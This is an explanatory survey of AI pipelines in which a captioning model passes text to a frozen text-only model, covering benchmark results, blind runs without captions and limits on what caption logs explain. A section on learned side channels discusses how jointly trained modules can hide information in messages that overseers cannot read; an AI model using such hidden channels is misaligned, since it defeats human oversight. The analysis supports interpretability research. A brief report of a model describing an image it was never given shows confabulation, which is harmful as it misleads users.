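# Pipelines of frozen models that communicate only through captions and prompts

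## What a text-only pipeline is and what is claimed for it

A text-only pipeline is a chain of AI models in which one model turns an image into words and another, which handles only text, uses those words to answer a question, describe the scene or plan an action. Engineers use each model as released, without training them to work together, and connect them with ordinary sentences or lists, so a person can read everything that passes between them. Since 2021 researchers have built such systems to answer questions about photographs, summarise video and direct robots.

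The names of the parts differ from paper to paper. The *captioner* is the module that receives the image and writes text about it; some papers call it a perceiver, a sensor or a translator. The *caption* is any text the captioner passes on, whether a sentence, a list of objects or a reply to a question. The *reader* is the text-only language model that receives the caption and answers. It is also called a reasoner, or a *planner* when it outputs a series of steps for a robot or a program to carry out. A module is *frozen* if it runs as released, with none of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) changed for the task or for the other modules. The usual alternative to such a pipeline is an *end-to-end model*, a single vision-language model that feeds image features (long lists of numbers) straight into its language model.

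### How Socratic Models describes a photograph

*Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a general framework in which any set of pretrained models can be joined by prompts. Its simplest system describes photographs using only two models, CLIP and GPT-3, both from OpenAI. CLIP scores how well a piece of text fits an image but does not write text. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, continues the text it receives but cannot process images.

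A photograph goes through three steps. First, CLIP compares it with ready-made lists of place names, object names, four types of image (photo, cartoon, sketch, painting) and six phrases for the number of people, from none to many. The best-scoring entries fill the gaps in a template. The template introduces a captioning bot, states the type of image and the number of people, gives three places where someone may have taken the photo, lists some objects that may be in it, and ends where a short creative description should begin. Second, GPT-3 continues the text. The system samples 20 continuations, with a setting that makes them vary. Third, CLIP scores every continuation against the photograph, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. As a formula, the output is CLIP₃(GPT-3₂(CLIP₁(image))), where the subscripts give the order of the steps.

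In this pipeline, CLIP is the captioner, GPT-3 is the reader, and the filled template is the caption, although the final output is also a caption in the everyday sense. The filled template, a short paragraph, is all GPT-3 receives about the photograph. CLIP uses the image again in the third step, but only to score and select among sentences GPT-3 has already written. A log of the run therefore contains GPT-3's whole input, all its candidate sentences and CLIP's scores, but no explanation of why one candidate scored higher than another.

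Zeng and colleagues tested the system on 100 random photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with human-written descriptions. They kept the sample small because each run cost about $150 in GPT-3 fees. The main score was CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording of a description matches human descriptions of the same picture. It counts shared words and short phrases, gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection, and can exceed 100. The pipeline scored 44.5. ZeroCap, the best earlier method not trained on the task, scored 18.0, while ClipCap, which was trained on COCO's images and descriptions, scored 152.4.

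These figures are old, but the gap is still informative because part of it has nothing to do with vision. The score rose to 76.3 when Zeng and colleagues added three random captions from COCO's training set to the prompt. Those captions held no information about the test photographs and conveyed only COCO's plain style. For one picture, ClipCap produced "A wooden table sitting in front of a window", while the pipeline produced "This image shows an inviting dining space with plenty of natural light." Another part of the gap comes from missing content. Zeng and colleagues note that the system seldom captures the colour of a shirt, the expression on a face or the position of one object relative to another. If such a detail appears in the output but was not in the template, GPT-3 introduced it and CLIP at most let it through.

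### Training a connector instead

The year before, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) had joined vision to language in another way in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. Their system is called Frozen, but only its language model, which has 7 billion parameters, is frozen. They trained its vision network from scratch on about three million captioned images. This network converts each image into two vectors of the same form as those the language model uses internally for pieces of words, and the vectors go in ahead of the text. During training, the language model has to produce the image's caption, and the error signal passes back through it, without altering it, to update the vision network.

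In Frozen, the vision network learns to output vectors that make one particular language model produce the right words. These vectors don't correspond to sentences, and people can't read them. A text-only pipeline doesn't train the captioner and the language model to work together, so its captions can only rely on how the language model already responds to the words in them. Frozen is not a text-only pipeline for two reasons. Its vision network is trained for a specific language model, and it passes that model vectors instead of text.

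### From PICa to SeeingEye

Later in 2021, a group at Microsoft dropped the connector. *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2021) presented PICa, which gives GPT-3 a machine-written caption, a question and up to 16 solved examples. On OK-VQA, a visual question answering (VQA) dataset whose questions need outside knowledge, such as when people invented the type of vehicle in the picture, PICa scored 48.0%, against 39.4% for the best system trained on the full dataset. On VQAv2, whose questions mostly concern visible detail, it scored 56.1%, against 73.8% for a trained model. GPT-3 could supply general knowledge, but not details the caption left out. The word "frozen" needs qualifying here, because Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned the captioner on COCO, the collection from which the test photographs also come. With a captioner trained on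 other images, PICa scored 46.0% on OK-VQA.

The next systems tried to get more of the picture into the text. *Plug-and-Play VQA* (Tiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the question to guide the captioner. A matching model finds the image patches relevant to the question, the captioner describes random samples of those patches, and the reader receives 100 captions instead of one. In one example, the picture shows a cat on a bed. Given general captions, which mention the cat, the bed and a laptop, the reader answered that the comforter had a houndstooth pattern. Given captions of the relevant patches, which mention plaid, it correctly answered "plaid". The system with 11 billion parameters beat Flamingo, an 80-billion-parameter DeepMind model with extensive joint training on images and text, by 8.5 points on VQAv2.

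Img2LLM, the system Guo, Li and colleagues present in *From Images to Textual Prompts*, picks possible answers out of the captions, generates a question for each, and gives the reader these question-answer pairs. With a 30-billion-parameter reader, captions alone gave 46.1% on VQAv2, pairs alone gave 57.9%, and both together gave 59.5%. The pairs come from captions of the same image, so extra visual content is unlikely to account for the whole gain. Guo and colleagues credit much of it to the format, which demonstrates the task to a model that had only learned to continue text.

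*Towards Language Models That Can See* (Berrios, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) describes LENS, a system that returns to captioning images without using the question. LENS can combine tags, attributes and up to 50 captions per image, but for question answering it uses only the captions. It trains no parameters to connect vision and language, and it scored 62.6% on VQAv2, compared with 56.3% for the largest Flamingo and 65.0% for BLIP-2, which trains a small connector. On OK-VQA the largest Flamingo was still ahead, with 50.6% to LENS's 43.3%.

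End-to-end models nevertheless became the norm. Sankar and Xu (2026) observe in *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder* that virtually every production model now connects an image encoder to its language model through a learned bridge. Interest in the older text-only pipelines revived when strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 appeared. These models could not take images as input, and the pipelines were an attractive way to add vision without retraining them.

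*SeeingEye* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, pairs a captioner, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, with a reader, a text-only model with 8 billion. The captioner can call tools, such as ones that read printed text or crop the image, and it keeps a structured record with a full description and a rating of its own confidence. If the reader's confidence is too low to answer, it writes a request for the missing detail and the captioner tries again, for at most three rounds. In the paper's worked case, the question is about an animal on a poster, but the first record mentions only a church building. The captioner then divides the image into a grid, describes the part with the poster, and adds that a person there is holding a dove, which allows the reader to answer. *Be My Eyes* (2025) divides the work similarly, between a "perceiver" and a "reasoner" that sends it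 questions.

On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, SeeingEye scored 60.78%, compared with 51.56% for an end-to-end model with 32 billion parameters and 48.33% for the small captioner on its own. The lead over the larger model is less certain than it looks, because that model reached 60.67% in the best of three runs, using similar resources per question. The reader's quality cannot fully explain SeeingEye's score either, since an agent with the same reader, which could call a vision model as a tool, scored 50.67%. It is hard to tell how much the repeated rounds contribute, because the reported results conflict. Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 34.21% with one round to 44.62% with three on the vision subset of a harder test, MMMU-Pro, but their main results give 33.33% for that subset and 44.62% for the standard one.

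The newest of these systems, by Sankar and Xu, replaces the captioning model with object detectors and a fixed program that turns the detections into text. The program gives each distance as one of the ranges used in the answer options. An unmodified 7-billion-parameter language model that read this text correctly answered 78.9% of multiple-choice questions about a robot's surroundings on a campus, compared with 74.6% for an end-to-end model with a language model of the same size. The system is only partly frozen, because Sankar and Xu had fine-tuned the detectors on recordings from the same campus.

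### Why people build them

The most practical reason to use a text-only pipeline is to avoid the computation that joint training requires. According to Guo and colleagues, training Flamingo took two weeks on 1,536 of Google's TPU chips, and a developer who wants a different language model inside such a system has to train again. A pipeline needs some programming and a prompt. "No training" means that the parts are not trained jointly, but what connects them sometimes is trained. Guo and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a model on text datasets to generate their questions.

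Tiong and colleagues argue that the same design lets developers replace each component as better ones appear, without changing the others. When Zhang and colleagues replaced SeeingEye's 8-billion-parameter reader with a 14-billion-parameter one and kept the captioner, accuracy on a development set rose from 52.67% to 54.67%.

Researchers also claim readability as an advantage. Sankar and Xu list "auditability" among the advantages that do not depend on beating end-to-end models. Zhang and colleagues contrast their record, which they call transparent, with the "black box" inside a single vision-language model. Zeng and colleagues made the broadest version of the claim in 2022. In their discussion of wider impacts, they describe language as an "interpretable window" into how such systems behave, one that people without expertise can use too.

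### The claim and the doubt

In its weaker reading, the claim is only that the messages are in plain language. This is true by construction, and anyone can open the log and see what the reader received. In its stronger reading, that the messages are a window into *behaviour*, the claim also implies that the reader answered as it did because of what the caption contained, and would have answered differently if the caption had been different. The experiments that Zeng and colleagues report alongside the claim score descriptions and video retrieval, and those scores cannot establish whether the stronger reading is true.

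In PICa, GPT-3 sometimes has to answer questions about details that the caption leaves out. One test photograph is captioned "A computer monitor sitting on top of a desk," and the question is what kind of sign is above the doorway. GPT-3 answered "exit", as did the people who labelled the picture, although the caption mentions neither a doorway nor a sign. Yang and colleagues attribute this success to common sense, since a sign above a doorway may well be an exit sign. The solved examples in the prompt may also have helped, because the system picks them for their similarity to the new picture and question. For another photograph, the caption mentions a man flying through the air on a snowboard, and the question is what colour his jacket is. GPT-3 answered "black", but the jacket is red.

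In both cases the reader filled the gap from its *prior*, meaning the answer it would give, and how confidently, from the question and its training alone. In symbols, a pipeline draws its answer from p(answer | question, caption), and the prior is p(answer | question). A *blind run* measures the prior by removing the caption and changing nothing else. Sankar and Xu did this with their campus questions, which have three options each. Their 7-billion-parameter reader got 41% right without a description of the scene, where chance gives 33%, and 79% with one, so the description accounts for most of its accuracy above chance. On other tasks, the image can add much less. Zeng and colleagues mention that when they asked for captions to illustrated articles, the language model did about as well from the article text alone.

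Other systems also rely on their language model's priors. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues called the strength of Frozen's language model a "double-edged sword" because it let the system do surprisingly well without the image. With no examples in the prompt, Frozen answered 29.5% of VQAv2 questions correctly, and a version that had only ever received blacked-out images answered 26.2%. However, a caption in good English is easier to mistake for an explanation than the two vectors Frozen uses to represent an image.

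The exit sign example partly supports the case for readable messages, because a careful person who compares the caption with the answer can see that the fact came from somewhere else. This check fails when the caption does contain the fact. Another of PICa's captions mentions a silver refrigerator in a kitchen, and GPT-3 answered "silver" when asked what colour the fridge is. It may have taken the word from the caption, or it may have given the same answer without it, since silver is a common colour for a fridge. The log would be the same in either case. To tell them apart, someone has to remove the caption, or change the colour in it, and run the reader again.

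## The theoretical argument: what freezing rules out and what it leaves open

The argument for analyzing a pipeline through its captions can be stated exactly in information theory. The model that answers receives the caption C and the question Q but never the image X, so its answer A depends on X only through C. Two images with the same caption and question will therefore get the same answer, apart from sampling randomness.

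C has to include everything in the prompt that varies with the image, which can be more than a description. PICa's solved examples belong in C because they depend partly on the test picture. In a system with several rounds, such as SeeingEye, C is the whole exchange. In the system that Zeng and colleagues built for describing photographs, the image also reaches the output by a second route, because CLIP makes the final choice among 20 sentences. That choice can add at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits to what the template carries. Zeng and colleagues dropped this step for illustrated articles, so there the image affects the output only through C.

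### The caption as an upper limit

The *data processing inequality* is a theorem according to which processing a message cannot add information about its source. For a text-only pipeline it takes this form:

I(A;X | Q) ≤ I(C;X | Q)

The left side is the *conditional mutual information* between answer and image. It measures, in bits, how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the image for someone who already knows the question, and it is zero if the two are independent. In words, the answer cannot carry more information about the image than the caption does. The proof is short. The information that caption and answer jointly carry about the image splits up in two ways:

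I(C;X | Q) + I(A;X | C,Q) = I(A;X | Q) + I(C;X | A,Q)

The second term on the left is zero because the image can affect the answer only through the caption. The last term cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. The last term is also the amount by which the answer falls short of the limit, which is the information about the image that the caption contains but the answer does not reflect.

The limit on how many bits a caption can carry is usually generous. *StateBridge* (2026), a paper on letting language models exchange internal vectors instead of text, gives the capacity of a message as K·log₂ V bits for K tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of V. With 64 tokens and a vocabulary of about 150,000, the capacity is roughly 1,101 bits, while picking one of four answer options takes two. A caption of that length has room for the needed fact, but the captioner may have filled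 it with other facts.

If two images need different answers but produce the same caption, no model that sees only the caption can get both right, however well it reasons. In *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that in end-to-end models, the step connecting image features to the language model keeps what words express easily and loses fine geometry. On their tests, which include distorted characters and text hidden in pictures, 15 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, scored at or near zero. Fine-tuning only the language part of a 7-billion-parameter model left its accuracy on hidden text at 0%, while fine-tuning only the vision part raised it to 86.7%. The gain did not carry over to tasks in a different visual style. The result supports the case against captions only by analogy, because end-to-end models pass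 on features, which hold far more than a sentence. Gao and colleagues accept that reasoning in text is adequate for many questions about what a picture contains.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove that a single language model with the full context can do at least as well as a group of models working from messages, because it could write the same messages itself and apply the same decision rule. The proof concerns the best possible use of the context, which real models may not achieve. According to *PACE* (2026), a paper on the trade-offs of multi-agent systems, the argument holds only if both sides use the same number of reasoning tokens and the single model does not get worse as its context grows. The SeeingEye pipeline can therefore outscore a larger end-to-end model that has the image itself, without contradicting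 the theorem.

### A complete record can still fail to explain

An upper limit doesn't guarantee that the reader uses the caption. Suppose a reader always answers "yellow" when asked about the colour of a banana. Its answers carry no information about the image, so I(A;X | Q) is zero and the inequality holds for every possible caption. If nine in ten of the test bananas are yellow, this reader is right 90% of the time. The captions have no effect on its answers, even though the log of them is complete and readable.

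The design guarantees that the text contains all the information about the image that reached the reader. The stronger reading of the claim is that the text also explains the answer, and the inequality does not settle whether it does.

A reader that does depend on the caption can copy an answer out of it or combine its contents with the reader's own knowledge. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) designed a test to distinguish these cases in small networks whose modules exchange messages. In their main network, one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is, so answering "Where is the football?" requires both. In one input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. He and Wu replace the message about the holder with the one from another input, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. A receiver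 that ignores the message still answers "room", one that passes on an answer already contained in the message says "kitchen", and one that looks Bill up in its own memory says "hospital".

He and Wu's four main models gave the "hospital" type of answer in 97% of cases. Another model with a shared message channel barely used it. Two further models differed only in their training data. One passed on finished answers and the other combined the message with its memory, although the two looked the same in accuracy and in how cutting the channel affected them. These messages are vectors, and the modules trained together, so the percentages don't transfer to captions. But the experiment shows that systems with a working channel and a high score can divide the work between their modules in very different ways.

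He and Wu also prove that, with the channel off, the receiver can be no more accurate than the best guess from the question and its own memory, because its answer depends only on those two. This limit applies to blind runs of a text-only pipeline, where the reader's weights serve as the memory. The models scored well below the limit: cutting the channel lowered their accuracy by 69 to 78 points from about 98%, while the best possible guess from memory would have scored roughly 47% to 53%. A model without an input it normally receives can do worse than its knowledge allows, so a blind run may understate how much the prior could supply.

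### Why frozen modules do not develop a code

Freezing rules out one kind of hidden communication, the *learned side channel*, which carries information in a form that training has made useful to the receiver but that the message's plain meaning does not show. Suppose a captioner began its captions with "a photo of" for dogs and "a picture of" for cats. This would help only if the reader responded to the difference, and the habit would spread only if something rewarded the captioner when the reader did so. Joint training provides both the response and the reward, which is how Frozen's unreadable vectors come to work.

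In a text-only pipeline of frozen models, neither the captioner nor the reader updates its weights in response to captions or wrong answers. The captions may contain accidental regularities, and the reader may respond to them, but neither model can adapt to make them more useful. This is an advantage over joint training, and it follows from the design without any experiment.

The argument covers only codes that the modules would have to develop together. Both models may have learned from overlapping web text, and shared habits from that text can convey meaning that the captions and prompts don't state. Some systems also pass information or feedback by other routes.

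A captioner that receives the question can answer it without the reader. Asked about the banana's color, it writes "the banana is yellow", and the reader only has to repeat the word. The record is still complete, but the captioner has made the decision, and it has its own prior. If it wrote "yellow" because bananas usually are, its guess now looks like an observation. Rewarding the captioner for the reader's correct answers would strengthen its tendency to answer the question itself. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, designed their VISTA system to prevent this. Its captioner receives the image and one short query at a time, without the original question, the answer options or the earlier exchange, and has instructions to refuse any query that requires inference.

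People can also pass a training signal between modules whose weights never change. Zeng and colleagues wrote their prompt templates by hand, and a developer who tries several templates and keeps the one with the best score is doing a little training. The signal is weak, since picking the best of 100 templates conveys at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits about the test. A template is the same for every image, so it cannot carry information about any particular one, but it can change how the reader treats captions in general and what it answers when they lack the needed fact. The three COCO captions that Zeng and colleagues added to their prompt had this kind of effect.

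Developers can also word the caption to match the answers, as Sankar and Xu did when their program expressed distances in the same ranges as the answer options. Anyone can see this match in the log. The reader then depends on the caption, but it may only be matching two phrases.

### How the prior and the caption combine

An example with invented numbers shows how much a caption's meaning can depend on the reader. Someone asks what colour the banana in a photograph is. Before seeing a caption, the reader assigns a probability of 0.90 to yellow, 0.08 to green and 0.02 to all other colours together. The captioner omits the colour for 90% of yellow bananas and 50% of the rest, on the assumption that yellow is hardly worth mentioning. It writes "green banana" for half of the green bananas and, by mistake, for 1% of bananas of other colours. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the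 probability of the caption given that colour, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one.

| Colour | Prior | Chance of a caption with no colour word | Probability after that caption | Chance of "green banana" | Probability after that caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Green | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Other | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

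The caption "green banana" overturns the prior that the banana is yellow. A caption with no colour word raises the probability of yellow from 0.90 to 0.94, because this captioner is more likely to omit the colour of a yellow banana than of a green one.

That inference is sound only if the reader's estimate accounts for when the captioner mentions colour. If the captioner never does, silence is equally likely in every case and the probability of yellow should stay at 0.90. If it names the colour of 99% of bananas that aren't yellow and 10% of those that are, silence should raise that probability to 0.999. The caption could be identical in both cases. A frozen reader hasn't been trained on its captioner's output, so at best it can rely on patterns in the human-written captions it was trained on, which may be a poor guide. Zeng and colleagues' system, whose template has no slot for colours,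 described one photograph of bananas as an outdoor market selling "everything from plantains to Japanese bananas". ClipCap, the trained system, wrote "A bunch of bananas sitting on top of a table." Neither caption gives a colour, and in the template's case, at least, the omission is not evidence of one.

A sensible reader may also reject a caption that names the colour. In the example, "green banana" outweighs the prior because the captioner calls only 1% of yellow bananas green. If that rate rose above about 4.4%, yellow would again be the better answer, since 0.90 × 0.044 ≈ 0.08 × 0.5. So a reader that answers "yellow" after "green banana" may have ignored the caption, or may have used it but given it too little weight to change the answer. The log contains neither the prior nor the error rate needed to tell which happened.

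Zeng and colleagues mention an alternative to prompting in which one model supplies an explicit prior and another supplies the evidence, as developers have done in speech recognition. With this approach, the weight of the prior is a number that an engineer can inspect and change. In a prompted pipeline, the model that reads the prompt does the weighing internally and need not follow Bayes' rule.

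### The bound in the VISTA paper

Ye and colleagues argue that narrowing the channel keeps a reader from learning spurious patterns, and they support this with a theorem. Unlike the readers above, VISTA's reader is not frozen. It learns by reinforcement learning to question the frozen captioner, which gives at most T replies, each from a finite set Σ that includes the refusal. The theorem concerns the *generalisation gap*, the difference between the reader's average loss on its training examples and on new ones, where the loss lies between 0 and 1. With natural logarithms and |Σ| for the number of possible replies, the informal version is:

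expected gap ≤ √(2 · T · log |Σ|)

The smallest channel that can carry any information has one reply with two possible values. The formula then gives a bound of √(2 × 0.693), or about 1.18. When the loss is between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out. The bound is even looser for larger channels. VISTA allows up to 24 replies, and even if each has only two possible values, the bound is about 5.8.

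The full proof in the paper's Appendix A gives no tighter bound. It starts from √(2I/n), where n is the number of training examples and I is the information in the trained reader's weights about the captioner's replies, given the questions and correct answers. This could be small if n is large. Ye and colleagues then replace I with its maximum, n·T·log |Σ|, and n cancels out. They describe the result as independent of the amount of training data, which also means that more data cannot improve it. For their 641 training questions, the bound is below 1 only if I is under about 320 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the appendix contains no argument that it is.

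The starting formula also has a problem. Ye and colleagues attribute it to Steinke and Zakynthinou's *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020), which uses a different quantity. That paper pairs each training example with an unused one from the same source and measures how well the trained model reveals which of the two it learned from. Memorising questions and answers raises this measure. It does not raise the one Ye and colleagues use, because they treat the questions and answers as already known.

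An extreme case shows why the difference matters. Suppose the captioner refuses every query. It then has only one possible reply, and because log 1 is zero, the formula puts the gap at zero. Yet the reader could memorise the correct answer to every training question, score perfectly on those and fail on new ones. The appendix's formula therefore cannot hold as stated. VISTA may still resist spurious cues, but that has to be tested by experiment. Ye and colleagues say that the bound gives no guarantee under a change of distribution without further assumptions.

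The captioner that always refuses also amounts to a blind run. Narrowing the channel limits what the reader can learn from the image but doesn't change its prior, because the question still arrives in full, so more of the answer has to come from the prior. Ye and colleagues dealt with this separately, when they chose their training questions. They gave 2,118 candidates to three models without the images, two attempts each, and discarded every question that at least one model answered correctly both times, which left 691. Lucky guesses explain some of the discarded questions, but the filter would have been unnecessary if a narrow channel stopped the reader from relying on its prior.

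### The caption as a global workspace

A text-only pipeline resembles the mind as described by *global workspace theory*, in which information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace and is broadcast to many specialised modules. Yoshua Bengio's "consciousness prior", an assumption about how a model should represent the world, brings a similar bottleneck to machine learning. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) argue that if the theory is right, it would be easy to make conscious *language agents*, programs that store their observations, beliefs and plans as sentences and use a language model to process them. They require that modules work in parallel and compete for entry to the workspace, and that the workspace maintains and manipulates what enters and broadcasts the results back to enough of the modules. They suggest that images could enter such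 an agent as captions. But in their account the language model "performs all of the relevant information processing of the system", so if the shared text is the workspace, the weights that decide what follows from it lie outside. Anyone who reads the text can see what information is available to the agent but has to infer how the agent uses it. He and Wu's experiments give reason not to infer this from the architecture, since their networks with a workspace variously ignored its contents, passed them on or combined them with stored knowledge. A plain captioner and reader have even less in common with the theory. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports only "limited contact" with it for a channel between two agents, because such a channel has a single receiver and no competition for entry. A caption sent to one reader has the same limitations.

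## Experiments that take the caption away

If a reader depends on its caption, its accuracy should fall in a blind run, which leaves the caption out. Any accuracy that remains comes from luck or from the reader's prior. Anyone who can run the pipeline can run this test, because it needs no access to a model's weights.

### Captions for Wikipedia articles

Zeng and colleagues describe a blind run in an appendix to their paper. They used Concadia, a collection of images from Wikipedia articles with two kinds of text. A description covers what is visible, such as "a portrait of a man with a beard in a suit". An article caption links the image to the article, as in "a photo of Abraham Lincoln". The pipeline wrote both kinds. GPT-3 received the text of the article and a list of objects that CLIP had found in the image, and for the blind run Zeng and colleagues left out the list. These are the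 CIDEr scores on the 9,691 test images:

| System | Article captions | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system trained on Concadia | 11.3 | 17.4 |
| GPT-3 with article and object list | 38.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-3 with article only (blind) | 40.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-3 with a human-written description added | 93.8 | not tested |

Without the list, article captions got slightly better and descriptions slightly worse. GPT-3 beat the earlier system on both tasks even when blind, although that system had trained on 77,534 of the collection's images.

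Zeng and colleagues give three possible explanations, which could all be true. Information from the image may matter more for descriptions than for article captions. Article captions may resemble the articles so closely that a language model can write them from the article alone. GPT-3's training data may also have included some of the same Wikipedia pages. They say separating these explanations would take further work.

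The last row of the table suggests that the object list was part of the problem. With a human-written description of the image, GPT-3's score for article captions more than doubled. Some of that gain probably comes from words the description shares with the article caption, but a gain this large makes it unlikely that the images held no useful information. A blind run measures only what one captioner's text contributes, which can be close to zero even when a better description of the image would help a lot.

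### Blind scores in *Be My Eyes*

*Be My Eyes* includes blind scores for two much stronger readers, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 (here, GPT-4o restricted to text). The main captioner is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. At the start, only the captioner has the image and the question. The reader asks about both, and the two models exchange messages for up to five turns. In the blind condition, the reader receives the question directly and answers without the captioner.

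The tests were MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MathVista (mathematics with charts and diagrams) and MathVision (problems from mathematics competitions). Accuracy is in per cent:

| Reader | Condition | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Blind | 54.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | With fine-tuned captioner | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4 | Blind | 48.9 | 29.4 | 30.9 | 28.8 |
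| GPT-4 | With captioner as released | 62.7 | 49.1 | 65.1 | 30.6 |

How much the captioner adds depends heavily on the test. For DeepSeek-R1, the gain is 35.6 points on MathVista but only 5.9 on MathVision, where DeepSeek-R1 without captions beat GPT-4o with the image (36.4%). MMMU-Pro is a version of MMMU that leaves out questions models could answer without the image, but DeepSeek-R1 still answered more than a third of it with neither image nor caption.

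The DeepSeek-R1 system is not a frozen pipeline, because its developers fine-tuned the captioner. They used 12,145 questions, each with a conversation in which GPT-4o played both captioner and reader, after discarding questions that GPT-4o could answer without the image and those that no sampled conversation answered correctly. The captioner also receives the question and gives the final answer after the discussion, so strictly speaking the reader only helps it reach that answer. The GPT-4 system in the table is closer to a frozen pipeline because its captioner lacks this fine-tuning, but that captioner also receives the question and gives the final answer.

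This arrangement makes the gains hard to interpret. On MathVista, the released captioner scored 65.1% by itself, the same as when it worked with GPT-4. The pipeline's whole lead over the blind reader on that test could therefore have come from the captioner's own answers. That is less plausible on MMMU, where the captioner alone scored 54.0%, the blind reader 48.9% and the two together 62.7%. The published comparison removes the image, the captioner and the conversation all at once. A cleaner control would keep the conversation but give the captioner a blank image, removing only the visual content.

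### How a text-only model learns what things look like

High blind scores are less surprising given how much ordinary text describes the visible world. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label passages from several kinds of training text. The model labelled 27.7% of web passages and 33.4% of literary passages as naming visible things. It labelled 14.1% of web passages and 8.4% of literary passages as mentioning visual properties such as colour or shape. A model trained on enough such passages can learn that refrigerators are often silver without processing a picture of one.

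Han and colleagues then trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, connected each to a vision encoder (a network that turns images into features), and tested the results on 16 image benchmarks. They conclude that text prepares a model for vision in at least two separate ways. A *perception prior* helps it recognise what an image shows and read any text in it. This prior seems to come from broad, varied text, since web pages produced the best results on perception tasks and no narrower category consistently helped. A *reasoning prior* helps with problems that take several steps of inference, and it grew as the share of code, mathematics and science in the training text rose, up to about 75%. The models also needed text about the visual world, but only a small amount. The best mixture for image tasks had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text.

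The evidence for two separate priors is suggestive. Across 105 models with 3 billion parameters each, scores on general image questions correlated with scores on reading text and charts (0.37), and scores on knowledge questions correlated with scores on spatial and counting tasks (0.33). Correlations between the two groups were close to zero. The correlations within each group are modest, and Han and colleagues call the division a simplification. All the models had also trained on images before the tests, so the results concern how well text prepares a model for vision, while a blind run measures what a model can do without vision.

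The distinction still helps in interpreting blind scores, because a reader can answer correctly without the caption in two ways. It may guess what the picture probably shows, as GPT-3 may have done with the silver fridge, or it may work out the answer from a question that is nearly complete without the picture. The second is a likely reason why DeepSeek-R1, a model built for reasoning, leads GPT-4 by 13.8 points on MathVision when both are blind. In such cases the reader did not need a caption, so its correct answer is not evidence that it overrode one.

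Han and colleagues also trained models to answer questions about images without seeing them, before the usual training with images. Average scores rose by about 0.9 points for both models they tried. Scores rose by about two points on knowledge questions and fell by about one on reading text and charts. They advise against making this standard practice because a model should notice when an image is missing, which many models already fail to do. When they asked what was visible in an image they had not attached, Claude Opus 4.1 chose "the street" and described buildings and trees, while some other models asked for the image.

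### Blind scores on image and video benchmarks

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) found that many questions in the benchmarks of the time could be answered without the image, and that some had leaked into models' training data. It introduced MMStar, a set of questions that people had checked one by one for dependence on the image. None of the 16 vision-language models tested on MMStar reached an average score of 60%.

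*Understanding Long Videos with Multimodal Language Models* (2024) describes a system that, like a Socratic pipeline, collects information from video as text and passes it to a language model. Given only the question, the language model beat random choice on two sets of questions about videos, by 25.8 percentage points on part of EgoSchema and by 20.1 on NExT-QA. A version given a single frame also did surprisingly well. When a text-only pipeline scores well above chance on such a test, much of its lead may therefore come from the language model's prior knowledge.

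The models of late 2025 had the same weakness on a larger scale. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six image and video benchmarks, three of them medical. Without any images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. These are end-to-end models, so the result does not directly measure a pipeline. But it shows how easy the questions are to answer without the images, and pipeline developers use some of the same tests.

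Asadi and colleagues go further and claim that, for every model and benchmark they paired, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy that images added. Figures elsewhere in their paper contradict this. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32.1%) correctly without images and scored 68.8% with them. The images thus added 36.7 points, more than the model scored without them. The two sets of figures may come from different runs.

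Their most useful result for the method is that accuracy depends on whether the prompt mentions the missing image. GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told there was no image and asked for its best guess than when the image was removed without comment, on all three benchmarks where they compared the two. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the warning in 23 subjects, lower in 5 and the same in 2. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model responding as if an image were present uses patterns in the questions that it does not use when told to guess, but they did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a blind run that tells the model the image is missing can underestimate how well it answers without one, and two blind scores are comparable only if their prompts handle the missing image in the same way.

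A model that declines to answer raises a similar problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that stopped models from answering about blank images. Across blank and unrelated images, the rate of unfounded answers fell from 45–88%, depending on the model, to 3–18%. Most of the remaining unfounded answers came when the model was given a real image of the right type but not the one in question. After such training, a model would score close to zero in a blind run because refusals count as wrong, but its expectations about the world might be unchanged and could still affect its answers when it was shown an image.

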